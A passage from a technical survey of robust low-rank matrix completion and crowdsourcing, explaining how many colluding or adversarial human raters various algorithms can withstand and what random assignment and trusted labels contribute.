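Robustness also depends sharply on rank. Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2015), in *Completing Low-Rank Matrices with Corrupted Samples from Few Coefficients in General Basis*, describe a table with 10,000 rows, 10,000 columns and rank 1,000, in which about ten columns are corrupt. Each corrupt column has one huge entry, in the same row, and zeros elsewhere. Although every entry was visible, the convex method accepted all the corrupt columns as clean. They made up only about 0.1% of the table, but with 1,000 taste dimensions there are only about ten honest columns per dimension. With the λ that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the method flags a group of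 such corrupt columns only if it has fewer than about nine.

### Mixed tastes are harder to attack

Colluders do best when raters fall into separate groups, because few honest labels then bear on each group's opinion of an item. If every rater's preferences are instead a different mixture of all five tastes, every honest label on item X carries information about all five. Xu and colleagues note that stronger assumptions of this kind about the honest columns allow better guarantees.

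In *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026) show how to quantify the difference. They consider a list of unknown numbers and a set of measurements, each a sum of the unknowns with known weights. An adversary alters up to q of the measurements. Halder and colleagues prove that what can still be recovered with certainty is exactly what could be worked out whichever 2q measurements were deleted.

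Suppose the organiser already knows each rater's weights on the five tastes. Each label on item X is then a measurement of its five unknown taste values. If 100 honest raters have labelled X and all the weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, the five values remain certain with up to 94 false labels. With 95, they become completely uncertain, because by the theorem, recovery with Gaussian weights is either complete or impossible. If the raters instead form five separate groups, only about 20 honest labels measure a given group's opinion of X, and 20 false labels from raters who appear to belong to that group are enough to put it in doubt.

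The figure of 94 is optimistic for a real rating system, where the organiser must learn the weights from the same labels that the adversaries tampered with. Finding the best explanation of the altered measurements can also take impractically long. Still, the comparison shows that two tables with the same rank and incoherence can differ greatly in how many colluders they withstand. The theorem of Chen and colleagues describes the kind that withstands fewer.

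### Less hostile raters

Manipulator Pursuit does much better in simulations than it is guaranteed to, partly because the simulated adversaries do not use the best attack. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues tested their method on 400 by 400 tables of rank 4, giving all the colluders the same column. That column matched one honest rater's scores on the items that rater had labelled and was random elsewhere. At observation rates of 0.2 and 0.4, Manipulator Pursuit was consistently more accurate than standard completion and a method designed for scattered wrong entries. Its recovery stayed essentially exact with more colluders at the higher rate than at the lower one.

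When the adversarial raters entered independent random numbers, the method recovered the columns of 200 honest raters among 800 adversarial ones. This is consistent with the ceiling on the adversarial share, which applies to the worst possible columns. Random raters do not agree with one another, so each is in effect a group of one, and the method can easily flag all 800. Careless raters and uncoordinated spammers are therefore a much smaller threat than a few dozen people working together.

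Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee for a setting of this kind. It allows the rank and the number of corrupt columns to grow in proportion to the size of the table, up to a cubed logarithmic factor. It requires that the corrupt columns fall at random positions, that honest raters label a constant share of the items, and that the corrupt columns point in well-spread directions. The measure of how closely these directions align must stay below a constant. For k identical columns it equals √k, which is about 16 for 250 colluders and rises as more join, so the guarantee does not cover collusion on this scale.

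For adversarial raters, a wide gap therefore remains between the conditions Chen and colleagues proved sufficient and those they proved necessary. In the running example, the two bounds on γ differ by a factor of about 2,000, ignoring the unspecified constant. Chen and colleagues asked whether a better analysis could close the gap. The later theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not close it, because it assumes there are no coordinated attacks.

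Engineers have nevertheless used this theory well outside its guaranteed range. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) is a protocol for checking a computer's location from the delays in its internet connections, even though dishonest participants may misreport some of them. The paper cites the two conditions on p and the corrupt share, then tests matrix completion on 100 by 100 tables with corrupt shares from 0.1 to 0.4. Ignoring the constant, the condition on the corrupt share would allow less than 0.01, even at rank 1 and the highest observation rate tested. Any success at these shares is evidence about the particular false reports tested and doesn't guarantee recovery under the worst ones.

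### Why results on scattered errors do not help

Guarantees are much stronger when individual entries are corrupted rather than whole columns. In *Compressed Sensing and Matrix Completion with Constant Proportion of Corruptions*, Li (2011) proved that a convex method can exactly recover a low-rank table even when a constant share of the labels is wrong, provided the errors fall at random positions. The number of labels required has the same form as with clean data, about a constant times μr log² n per rater. The earlier theorem by Candès and colleagues on robust principal component analysis assumed that a fixed tenth of the table was visible.

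When errors are scattered, each wrong label conflicts with correct labels in both its row and its column. Colluders avoid both conflicts because their columns contain no correct labels and they can mislabel the same item.

Random positions are not always necessary. Wang and Wei (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Analysis for Nonconvex Robust Matrix Completion with General Thresholding Functions*, allow the errors to form any pattern, as long as they make up no more than a small share of each row and each column. That share can be at most of the order of

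$$\frac{1}{\kappa^2\mu^2r^2}$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one. Even in the best case, κ = 1, this comes to about 4% in the running example, times a constant. An adversarial rater breaks the condition with a column that is 100% false. Spreading the false labels evenly over the items would not rescue it, because the 250 columns would still be entirely false and each row would be 20% false.

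The simulations by Chen and colleagues fit this analysis. The method for scattered errors, which penalizes single wrong entries instead of whole columns, was not robust when the errors came from colluding raters.

### Approximate recovery with noise

Real raters are inconsistent, so no method can recover their scores exactly. Klopp and colleagues analysed a relative of Manipulator Pursuit that also splits the table into L and C. It penalises the squared mismatch with the labels instead of requiring an exact match, and it keeps every score below a known maximum. The organiser need not know the rank or the number of adversarial raters, and the honest columns need not be incoherent. Honest raters may label some items more often than others, as long as every item has a reasonable chance of being labelled. At most half of the raters may be adversarial.

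Write N_h for the number of honest labels, N_a for the number of adversarial ones and R for the number of raters. If the noise is no larger than the maximum score, the average squared error, as a fraction of the squared maximum score, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{r\max(m,R)+N_a}{N_h}+\varepsilon$$

apart from a constant and a logarithm. The part with the rank is the ordinary cost of completing a noisy table, and it shrinks as the honest raters give more labels. The other two parts come from the adversarial raters. If everyone labels at the same rate, N_a/N_h equals γ at any number of labels per rater.

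Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the running example gives the following values as the number of adversarial raters increases:

| Adversarial raters | 100 labels per rater | 1,000 labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Ten times as many labels reduce the bound by a factor of ten when there are no adversarial raters, but by only about 10% when there are 250. Predicting 0 for every cell would give an error of at most 1 on this scale, so once the constant and the logarithm are included, the bound is not useful with 250 adversarial raters and is informative only when there are few.

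The problem can get worse when raters choose how many items to label. If honest raters label 100 items each and the 250 adversarial raters label all 1,000, then N_a/N_h rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The method has no trimming step, but an organiser could lower this ratio by trimming the labels first.

The bound may overstate the harm to honest raters because it averages over the whole table, including the adversarial raters' own columns, which nobody needs to predict accurately. The separate ε in the formula is those columns' share of the table. Only N_a/N_h can represent damage to honest predictions.

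Klopp and colleagues also proved that no method can improve the worst-case dependence on N_a/N_h and ε by more than logarithmic factors. But their lower bound counts errors in C as well as in L, so it does not show that the error in the honest predictions alone must be this large. The lower bound is also proportional to the square of the noise level or the maximum score, whichever is smaller, while the upper bound uses the larger, so the two agree only when the noise is about as large as the scores. When raters are fairly consistent, the theorems therefore leave a wide range for the error that a fixed share of adversarial raters can make unavoidable.

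## Does it help if raters cannot choose what they label?

The attack that limits exact recovery relies on many colluders labeling the same item. In the impossibility theorem of Chen and colleagues, the adversary chooses both the false labels and the cells they go in. Colluders on a review site can also choose what they label, but a company that pays for labels usually assigns the items itself. If it assigns them at random, the same attack needs more colluders.

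### How many colluders the attack needs

Take the five groups of 200 honest raters again, with colluders who pose as members of one group and lie only about item X. An honest group has n/(μr) members, and a share p of them label X. If the colluders choose their own items, all γn of them can label X. Under random assignment at the same rate, only about pγn of them get the chance. The colluders match the honest group's labels on X when

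$$\text{self-selected:}\ \ \gamma n\ge\frac{pn}{\mu r}\qquad\qquad\text{assigned:}\ \ p\gamma n\ge\frac{pn}{\mu r}$$

When items are assigned at random, p cancels and the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/(μr). The theorem's limit is twice the figure for self-selected items, because only about half of the colluders in its proof label X. At 100 labels per honest rater, the attack needs 40 colluders under the theorem's limit and about 200 under random assignment. Collecting fewer labels reduces the number needed under the theorem's limit but not under random assignment.

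This is an inference from one attack, not a theorem. A better attack might need fewer than 200 colluders, and no method discussed so far provably withstands nearly that many when labels are sparse. The inference agrees with the results for completely filled tables, where raters cannot choose what they label and the limit is also of order 1/(μr). The guarantee for Manipulator Pursuit does not settle the sparse case. The corruption ratio it tolerates still shrinks with p, because trimming limits how many labels an adversarial rater contributes but not which items that rater labels.

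Chance also helps the colluders. Suppose each rater labels 100 items, and 100 colluders pose as members of one group. They compare assignments and lie about the one item, out of the group's 200, that the most colluders received. An average item goes to 10 colluders, but the most widely shared one typically goes to about 19, along with about 20 honest members of the group. The attack therefore starts to work with closer to 100 colluders than 200. This advantage shrinks as each item receives more labels.

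Letting raters skip items would not bring the original attack back, since only raters assigned X can label it. Assignment also ensures that the honest raters' items are random and independent of the false labels, as the guarantee for Manipulator Pursuit requires, provided the organiser draws the assignments at random and keeps them private.

None of this makes exact recovery possible in the running example, where the 250 adversarial raters outnumber any one group of honest raters. Random assignment also does little to reduce the average error when labels are noisy. The error bound of Klopp and colleagues holds wherever the false labels fall, so random assignment improves it only by stopping adversarial raters from labelling more than their share.

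Even paid platforms often let raters decide how much to label. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) describes 17 public crowdsourcing datasets. In one, 164 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether one sentence follows from another. They averaged 49 tasks each, but at least one of them did all 800. In another, about web search results, the average was 88 and the maximum 1,225. An organiser who wants the benefits of random assignment has to cap the number of labels per person as well as choose the items.

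### Finding the best items from assigned ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that random assignment can defeat a constant fraction of adversarial raters when the organiser wants only a list of the best items by the organiser's own standard, say the top 100 of 1,000, rather than a completed table. The share of items on the list is β, here 0.1, and the loss in average quality that the organiser will tolerate is t, on a scale from 0 to 1.

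Honest raters must make independent errors, and their expected ratings must roughly follow the organiser's. If the organiser rates one item above another by some margin, each honest rater's expected ratings must differ in the same direction by at least that margin divided by a number L. Raters who match the organiser on average have L = 1. If ratings are either good or bad and each rater agrees with the organiser 60% of the time, L = 5. Harsh and lenient raters can both qualify, since only the rough order matters.

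The organiser assigns each item to each rater with probability k/m, so a rater receives about k items. If a rater has more than 2k items, or an item has more than 2k raters, the organiser removes the excess assignments. After the ratings are in, the organiser personally rates two small random samples of items. Doing this last prevents colluders from adapting to the organiser's ratings.

An algorithm then estimates which items belong on each rater's list. Let A_ij be rater j's rating of item i, or 0 if there is none, and let S_ij, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which item i belongs on rater j's list. With R raters in all, the algorithm solves

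$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}S_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i S_{ij}\le\beta m\ \text{for every rater}\ j,\qquad \|S\|_*\le\frac{2}{\alpha t}\sqrt{\alpha\beta Rm}$$

Without the limit on the nuclear norm, the algorithm would build each rater's list only from that rater's few ratings. The limit forces the lists to resemble one another, so each rater's ratings affect other raters' lists even when the raters have rated none of the same items. In the running example, the limit is about 2,640 at t = 0.3. The nuclear norm of S would exceed 9,000 if all 1,250 raters had unrelated lists. If the 1,000 honest raters all had the same 100 items on their lists, their part of S would have a nuclear norm of 316.

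The limit must be large enough to allow for groups of adversarial raters as well as the honest raters. Adversarial raters can form up to 1/α groups that look just like the honest one with the items shuffled, and the algorithm cannot yet tell which group is honest. The proof also relies on a further factor of 2/t, but Steinhardt and colleagues do not know whether it is necessary.

Limiting the length of each list blocks a different attack. If the algorithm instead looked for all items rated above one half, spammers could rate a random half of the items as high as possible and the rest as low as possible. When only a tenth of the items are good, these long lists contain more ratings per unit of nuclear norm than honest lists do. In Steinhardt and colleagues' example, a block of spammers adds about 22% more to the objective per unit of norm than the honest block, so the algorithm would accept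 the spammers first.

#### From many lists to one

The algorithm uses the organiser's first sample of ratings to score each rater's list by how highly the organiser rated the items on it, then averages the αR lists with the best scores. When honest raters are a minority, only such trusted ratings can distinguish them from an equally large group of adversarial raters.

The average gives every item a number between 0 and 1, and a rounding step turns these numbers into a definite list. The algorithm lays the items end to end along a line, each taking up a length equal to its number. It then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, marks the line at intervals of 1 from there, and lists the items under the marks. An item's chance of selection equals its number, no item appears twice, and the list cannot exceed βm items. If a list does clearly worse than the average on the organiser's second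 sample, the algorithm draws again, which takes more computing time but no more labels. With β = 0.1 and t = 0.3, it needs at most about 133 draws on average.

#### Why it works

The proof has to control both the randomness of sparse ratings and the influence of adversarial raters. For the randomness, it multiplies the size of the noise, which is at most C√k for some constant C, by the largest nuclear norm that S may have. The product limits how far noise can favour any wrong choice of lists. It must be small compared with αβkR, the most that honest ratings of good items can add to the objective:

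$$C\sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{2}{\alpha t}\sqrt{\alpha\beta Rm}\ \le\ \frac{t}{2}\,\alpha\beta kR\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad k\ \ge\ \frac{16C^2}{\beta\alpha^3t^4}\cdot\frac{m}{R}$$

The formula for the number of labels required has high powers of α and t largely because it squares the loose limit on the nuclear norm.

The limit on a list's length applies to each rater separately, so adversarial raters can affect honest raters' lists only through the limit on the nuclear norm, which all raters share. False ratings can use up part of this shared limit. Steinhardt and colleagues bound how much the objective would rise if the shared limit were slightly higher. When the limit is generous, that rise is small, so adversarial raters who use up some of the limit can do only limited harm to the honest lists. This is the most original part of the proof. Earlier analyses of similar problems assumed that every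 row of the table has a true grouping, whereas adversarial raters may follow no pattern.

### What the guarantee costs

Up to constants and logarithms, the scheme needs

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3t^4}\ \text{ratings per rater}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\beta t^2}\ \text{trusted ratings}$$

The main theorem assumes at least as many items as raters and multiplies the first figure by m/R. When there are more raters than items, as in the running example, the appendix replaces m/R by 1. Neither figure grows if the numbers of raters and items grow together. Steinhardt and colleagues also suggest, without a proof, that with equal numbers of items and raters about log(1/α)/(min(α, β)t²) ratings per rater might be enough. For α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this gives:

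| Tolerated loss t | Ratings per rater | Ratings per rater if the conjecture holds | Trusted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 25 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 12,200 | 56 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 195,000 | 220 | 1,000 |

Even at t = 0.3, the proven figure of 2,400 ratings exceeds the 1,000 items available, and the derivation above also multiplies it by 16 and by the unspecified C². A figure that does not depend on the number of raters therefore helps only in very large pools. With 100,000 items and as many raters, 2,400 ratings would cover 2.4% of the items, or 39% with the factor of 16. At t = 0.1, the organiser would have to rate about 1,000 items personally. In the running example that is every item, so the raters would be unnecessary.

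Less accurate raters must each supply many more ratings to keep the same guarantee. The guaranteed loss is (L + 1)t, so moving from raters with L = 1 to raters who agree with the organiser only 60% of the time triples the loss. To restore the original loss, t must fall to a third of its value, which multiplies the ratings per rater by 81.

When four raters in five are honest and match the organiser on average, a much simpler method, picking the 100 items with the highest average ratings, does as well at t = 0.3. Under random assignment, about a fifth of the ratings on each item are adversarial, and these can shift the item's average by at most 0.2. Honest ratings make up 0.8 of the average, so the method loses at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in average quality, plus sampling noise. About 400 ratings per rater would keep the total loss below 0.3 without any trusted ratings.

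Averaging works only if raters are assigned their items, because colluders who chose their own could dominate any item's average. Even then, more ratings never bring the guaranteed loss below 0.25, and averaging guarantees nothing if half the raters are adversarial. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues can reach any loss above zero, however small the fraction of honest raters, given enough items and ratings.

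Either way, the result is a single list of good items. It doesn't show what any particular rater thinks of the 900 items left off it, and the guarantee doesn't cover the order of the items on it. Requiring honest raters to share the organiser's ranking is also a stricter assumption than low rank. If the 1,000 honest raters form five equal groups with different tastes, and the organiser shares the taste of one group, only those 200 people count as reliable. The other 800 are in the same position as the adversarial raters, so α falls from 0.8 to 0.16 and the number of ratings needed from each rater rises by a factor of 125, to about 300,000.

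### Judging raters by how often they agree

Many labelling jobs, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a duck, have right answers. The organiser can then try to estimate each worker's reliability and weight the answers accordingly. Ma and Olshevsky treat this estimation as a rank-1 matrix completion problem. Their matrix has a row and a column for every worker, and its entries come from how often two workers agree on tasks they share.

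In this model, an honest worker answers each task correctly with a fixed probability q, and honest workers' errors are independent. For yes-or-no tasks, a worker's skill is 2q − 1, which is 1 for a perfect worker and 0 for one who guesses. Two workers with skills of 0.8 and 0.5 agree on 70% of tasks on average. Doubling this share and subtracting 1 gives 0.4, the product of their skills. A table of these products for all pairs of honest workers has rank 1, and each adversarial worker added to the table corrupts one whole row and one whole column.

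The method estimates skills by alternating between rows and columns. If Ana's entry with Ben is 0.4 and the current estimate of Ben's skill is 0.5, then Ana's skill should be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Every worker who shares tasks with Ana provides one such estimate. The method discards the F highest and the F lowest, averages the rest and repeats. If at most F of these workers are adversarial, the remaining estimates lie within the range of the honest ones, so colluders cannot push Ana's estimated skill outside that range.

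Filtering alone does not guarantee the right answer, because two groups of rows and columns could settle on different values. The measurements form a network with a node for each row and each column, and a link joins a row to a column if the organiser has measured agreement between those two workers. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the method recovers the honest entries against every such corruption exactly when, for any two separate sets of nodes, at least one set contains a node with 2F + 1 or more links leading out of that set. Even after the filter removes 2F values, such a node still receives a value from outside its set, which brings the two groups' values together.

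Random assignment matters here because it spreads adversarial workers evenly, so that each worker's neighbours include about the same share of them. For a random network of n workers, Ma and Olshevsky derive a tolerable share of just under

$$\frac{1}{2\log\log n}$$

The paper concludes that any constant share of adversarial workers eventually becomes too large as the number of workers grows, but the limit falls very slowly. The formula still allows about 16% with ten billion workers, more than the Earth's population, and about 25% at the size of the running example.

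The formula suits sparse networks, but the exact condition gives a better answer for dense ones. If every worker shares tasks with every other, the condition holds for adversarial shares up to a little below a quarter, regardless of the number of workers. In the running example, 100 random labels per rater give almost every pair of raters some items in common, and the 20% adversarial share is below the limit. But two raters would share only about 10 items, so each measured agreement rate would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, whereas the theorem assumes exact entries.

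On a review site, the network may be sparse and adversarial accounts can choose whom they overlap with, so even a few could violate the condition. Ma and Olshevsky suggest that a site could add links by recommending random items for users to rate, which would make self-selected labelling a little more like assigned labelling.

#### Tests with adversarial workers

Their simulations show how much it matters whether adversaries can choose how many tasks to label. In the basic setting, 60 honest workers each label about 4% of 1,600 yes-or-no tasks, while 20 adversarial workers each label about 40%. The adversaries are therefore a quarter of the workers but supply about 77% of the labels. They are right only 30% of the time and form five groups, with all members of a group giving the same answers. The filtering method's error rate mostly stayed below 20%, while the rival methods' error rates were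 above 60%, which is worse than guessing.

When the adversaries labelled 5% of the tasks, about as many as honest workers did, almost all the methods had error rates below 50%. When they labelled 10%, they supplied about 45% of the labels and again dominated the results of the rival methods. A cap on labels per worker would therefore have prevented much of the damage without a new algorithm.

The filtering method did slightly better when the adversaries labelled more. It gives workers who are reliably wrong negative skills and counts their answers in reverse. Its error rate was highest, at about 35%, with adversaries who were right half the time. With the basic strategy, it tolerated up to 28 adversaries out of 80.

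Ma and Olshevsky also added artificial adversaries to the 17 real datasets, and their method was the most accurate on 16 of them. The exception was a dataset about surprise in news headlines, where the original workers were wrong 51% of the time. On five of the larger datasets, only Ma and Olshevsky's method withstood adversaries making up around half of the workers. The adversaries all gave the same answers, labelled half of the tasks and were wrong 90% of the time, which makes their answers unusually easy to reverse. On some datasets without added adversaries, other methods did better.

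This approach does not apply directly to preferences, because it describes each worker by a single number and treats disagreement as error. Two sincere raters with opposite tastes would disagree on most items, and the method would classify one of them as unreliable.

#### Looking for the honest subspace

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows honest workers to differ in more ways. A worker may be good at recognising terriers but often mistake one breed of hound for another. With K possible answers, a table of K² numbers describes how often the worker gives each answer to each kind of item. The agreement rate between two honest workers is then a sum of K² products, each with one factor from each worker. So the honest workers' columns in the table of agreement rates lie in a space of at most K² dimensions, much as honest raters' columns lie in a space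 of r tastes.

Colluding adversarial workers agree with each other in ways that need not fit this space. The algorithm first separates the low-rank part of the agreement table from isolated irregularities. It then tries to write each worker's column as a combination of a few others, and sorts the workers into two clusters based on whose columns are used in whose combinations. The organiser treats either the larger cluster or the one containing a worker known to be trustworthy as honest.

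In principle this needs only K² + 1 honest workers, where K is the number of possible answers. With three possible answers, ten honest workers among 60 would be enough. But Traganitis and Giannakis assume that adversaries cannot see honest workers' answers, which is plausible for assigned work but much less so on a public review site. They report tests but no theorem guaranteeing that the clusters will be correct.

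In the simulations, 60 workers, including the adversaries, each labelled about 20% of 5,000 items. When the adversaries gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest, the algorithm identified them almost perfectly. It less reliably detected adversaries who imitated honest workers' mistakes on the items they did not falsify. When 30% of the workers did this and falsified only a small share of the items, the algorithm put everyone in one cluster and detected no adversaries. Colluders who lie only about item X are the extreme case of this strategy, and assigning items at random does not expose them.

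## What if most raters are adversarial, and what do trusted labels buy?

In the running example, four raters in five are honest, but on a site where one person can open many accounts, the honest raters may be outnumbered. A sincere majority can also be wrong. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. When half the raters or fewer are honest, no method can reliably identify them from the labels alone.

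### Why an honest minority can't be identified

Suppose 1,000 honest raters share one taste and 2,000 adversarial raters join them, so α is 1/3. The adversarial raters form two groups of 1,000. Each group copies the honest raters' pattern of scores but moves the scores to different items.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Item 2 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Item 3 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

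Raters within each group agree with each other, and each group uses the same three scores equally often. Adversarial raters label as many items as honest raters, and if honest raters sometimes make mistakes, adversarial raters make them at the same rate.

The data therefore look the same whether A, B or C is the honest group. This means that any method's probability of choosing a given group is the same in all three cases. The probabilities for A, B and C add up to at most 1, so at least one is no more than 1/3. If that group is honest, the method succeeds at most a third of the time. More labels from the raters or more computing power would not help. Steinhardt and colleagues use this argument to explain why their scheme needs the organiser's own ratings when α is below one half.

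At α = 1/2, a single copy of the honest group is enough. When α is above 1/2, there are too few adversarial raters to copy an honest majority that shares one taste. If honest tastes differ, Xu and colleagues' lower ceiling of 1/(r + 1) applies instead. The symmetry argument doesn't depend on the kind of label, so it also applies to rankings built from comparisons.

Filling in the missing scores is the easier part of the problem. *High-Rank Matrix Completion and Subspace Clustering with Missing Data* (Eriksson and Balzano, 2011) proves that when every column of a table belongs to one of several low-rank groups, on the order of r log² m random labels per rater are enough to complete every column exactly, even when group membership is unknown. The number of raters must be much larger than the number of groups times the number of items, which is 3,000 here. With enough raters, an organiser could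 know the full opinions of all three groups and still not know which group to believe.

### A short list of candidates

Charikar and colleagues define two ways to handle an adversarial majority. In the first, list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns several candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. In the three-group example, the list would contain all three groups' tastes.

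Their main result of this kind treats each rater's complete column as a point with one coordinate per item. The organiser wants the average honest column. Honest raters vary around it with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. For well-behaved noise, such as Gaussian noise, the algorithm returns at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)\alpha}\ \text{candidates, the best with an error of order}\ \ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha s}}$$

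where the organiser can set s anywhere up to 1/2. With α = 1/3 and s = 0.1, the list has at most three entries. Leaving out constants and s, the guarantee weakens as follows when honest raters become rarer:

| Honest share α | Candidates | Proven error | Smallest possible error for a list of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.3σ | 1.0σ |
| 1/10 | 10 | 5.5σ | 1.5σ |
| 1/100 | 100 | 23σ | 2.1σ |

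Each error is a distance across all items combined. With 1,000 items, a single honest rater's column is typically about 32σ from the average, so an error of 2.3σ is small. But the whole error could fall on one item. Colluders who copy the honest raters on every item except X, where they shift their scores by 2σ, might not show up as a separate candidate.

The algorithm first gives each rater a separate estimate of the average column, close to that rater's own scores. All the estimates must lie inside one small ellipsoid. Adversarial raters can influence the honest raters' estimates only by changing the ellipsoid's shape, and those who change it a lot are detectable as outliers, so the algorithm removes them and tries again. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the procedure inside each cluster and returns one candidate per cluster. False columns that resemble honest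 ones can shift the honest candidate only a little, and very different ones end up in separate clusters.

A list can also help when honest raters are in the majority but disagree with one another. Charikar and colleagues show that the algorithm can treat any one group as the honest data and everyone else as adversarial. If the 1,000 honest raters in the running example form five groups of 200, each group makes up 16% of all raters. A list of six can then hold all five groups' tastes and one false one, even though the 250 adversarial raters outnumber each group. The tastes must be at least about 2.5σ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

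### Choosing from the list with trusted data

The other option, semi-verified learning, adds a small set of trusted data. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing among L candidates takes on the order of log L trusted data points. In the three-group table, one trusted score for item 1 is enough, because the candidates' predictions for it are 90, 10 and 50.

A method that needs k trusted points can also produce a list without trusted data. The organiser can run it on random sets of k untrusted raters instead, and after about (1/α)^k attempts, at least one set has probably contained only honest people.

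In the theorem about averages, a trusted data point is an honest rater's whole column. Averaging N trusted columns over 1,000 items leaves a squared error of about 1,000σ²/N, so reaching an error of 2.3σ with trusted columns alone would take nearly 190 of them. A handful may be enough if they are used to choose from the crowd's list.

*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) treats this as a special case of a problem in which each data point has its own probability of being corrupt. If every point's probability is at least one half, robust estimation is impossible in general. Adding a few points that have no chance of corruption can make the rest useful.

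Computing time sets a separate limit. Charikar and colleagues cite a result from *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2012) that finding the space of honest tastes is computationally hard when α is below r/m. With five tastes and 1,000 items, that means fewer than one rater in 200 is honest. The symmetry problem arises even when the honest share is much larger than that.

#### Longer lists for higher accuracy

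Trusted data can't select an answer that is better than anything on the list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, therefore asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate answer. They assume that honest columns have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the list must have

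$$L=\exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\delta^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates, where Θ means that upper and lower bounds match apart from a constant. The length does not depend on the number of items. Choosing from the list takes on the order of log L/δ² trusted columns. With α = 1/3, 1,000 items and all constants set to 1, this gives:

| Error δ | Candidates | Trusted columns with the crowd's help | Trusted columns without it |
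|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 19 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 10¹³ | 750 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 10⁵² | 12,000 | 100,000 |

The crowd is most useful when the organiser can accept a moderate error. Its advantage shrinks as δ falls and disappears at about δ = 0.035. The result is also far from practical, because the number of raters that the algorithm of Chen, Compton and colleagues needs is exponential in L and is already about 10⁵⁴ at δ = 0.5.

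### Few labels from very many raters

These lists need a complete column from each rater. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that two or three labels per rater can be enough if there is an enormous number of raters. In their model, each item has a true yes-or-no value, and each rater labels k randomly assigned items. Honest raters make independent errors with probability at most η. The organiser also learns the true values of some random items. Almost all the other values can then be recovered if

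$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2\eta)^k}$$

With ten labels per rater and no errors by honest raters, one honest rater in 1,023 is enough. If honest raters are wrong 20% of the time, the minimum rises to about one in 110.

The formula comes from counting the 2^k possible answer patterns for k yes-or-no questions. A randomly chosen rater gives the true pattern with probability at least α(1 − η)^k, which the condition makes greater than 1/2^k. The organiser can therefore rule out every pattern that at most 1/2^k of the raters gave. This keeps the true pattern and eliminates at least one false one, because the 2^k shares average 1/2^k and cannot all exceed it. If α is exactly at the limit, adversarial raters can make every pattern equally common, so the labels contain no information.

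With two labels per rater, the organiser can rule out at least one of the four possible patterns for each pair of items. For example, if "yes to X, no to Y" is impossible, then a yes to X implies a yes to Y. Every pair provides such an implication, so for each item, one of its two values settles at least half of the other items. The organiser provisionally assumes that every item has its less informative value and checks a random sample with trusted labels. If the whole sample fits, the assumption is probably right for nearly all the items. If one item doesn't fit, it has its more informative value, which settles at least half of the remaining items, and the organiser repeats the process on the rest. For larger k, the algorithm reduces sets of k items to sets of k − 1 in a similar way.

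In the three-group example, α is 1/3, so two labels per rater are enough if honest raters err less than 13% of the time. But the organiser needs several raters for every pair of items. The number of raters must be on the order of m^k, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 items, that is a million when k = 2 and 10³⁰ when k = 10.

The number of trusted labels needed grows with k but not with the number of items. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm needs about 4^k divided by the share of wrong answers the organiser will accept, again leaving out logarithms. If a tenth of the answers may be wrong, that is about 160 trusted labels for k = 2 and ten million for k = 10. They also show that a few hundred would be enough for k = 10, but their method for this takes time of at least m^k. Getting every answer right can require trusted labels for nearly all the items.

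Low-rank completion probably needs a larger honest share. If nobody labels more than k items, some table of rank k fits all the labels exactly, whatever they are. Meister and Valiant argue that such a table can represent at most about k different groups, so a low-rank method is unlikely to work when the honest share is below 1/k. With ten labels per rater, that threshold is one in ten instead of one in 1,024. Their own method relies on assigning items to raters. If colluders could choose their items, they could concentrate on the sets that contain item X and push the honest share there below what the method tolerates.

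### Comparisons in place of labels

Zeng and Shen use trusted answers to remove adversarial raters. The goal is to learn a rule that labels each item yes or no, such as a cutoff on a score computed from the item's features. Honest raters agree with this rule except for occasional errors, and adversarial raters may be the majority.

Suppose again that α is 1/3, and that honest raters never err. At most two thirds of the raters can be wrong about an item, so any answer that more than two thirds of them give must be right. The algorithm asks a random panel, which may by chance contain a larger share of adversarial raters than the pool, so it accepts the panel's answer only if about 92% agree. Otherwise it asks the trusted source, dismisses every rater in the pool who got that item wrong, and restarts. Adversarial raters therefore risk dismissal whenever they answer incorrectly.

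Each trusted answer removes at least about 4% of the pool at first. It lowers 1/α, where α is the honest share of the pool, by at least 1/8, so 13 trusted answers are enough to raise the honest share from a third to 70%. From then on, the algorithm accepts ordinary majority votes. Starting from α = 0.1, 69 trusted answers would be enough. Neither number depends on how many items the organiser needs to label.

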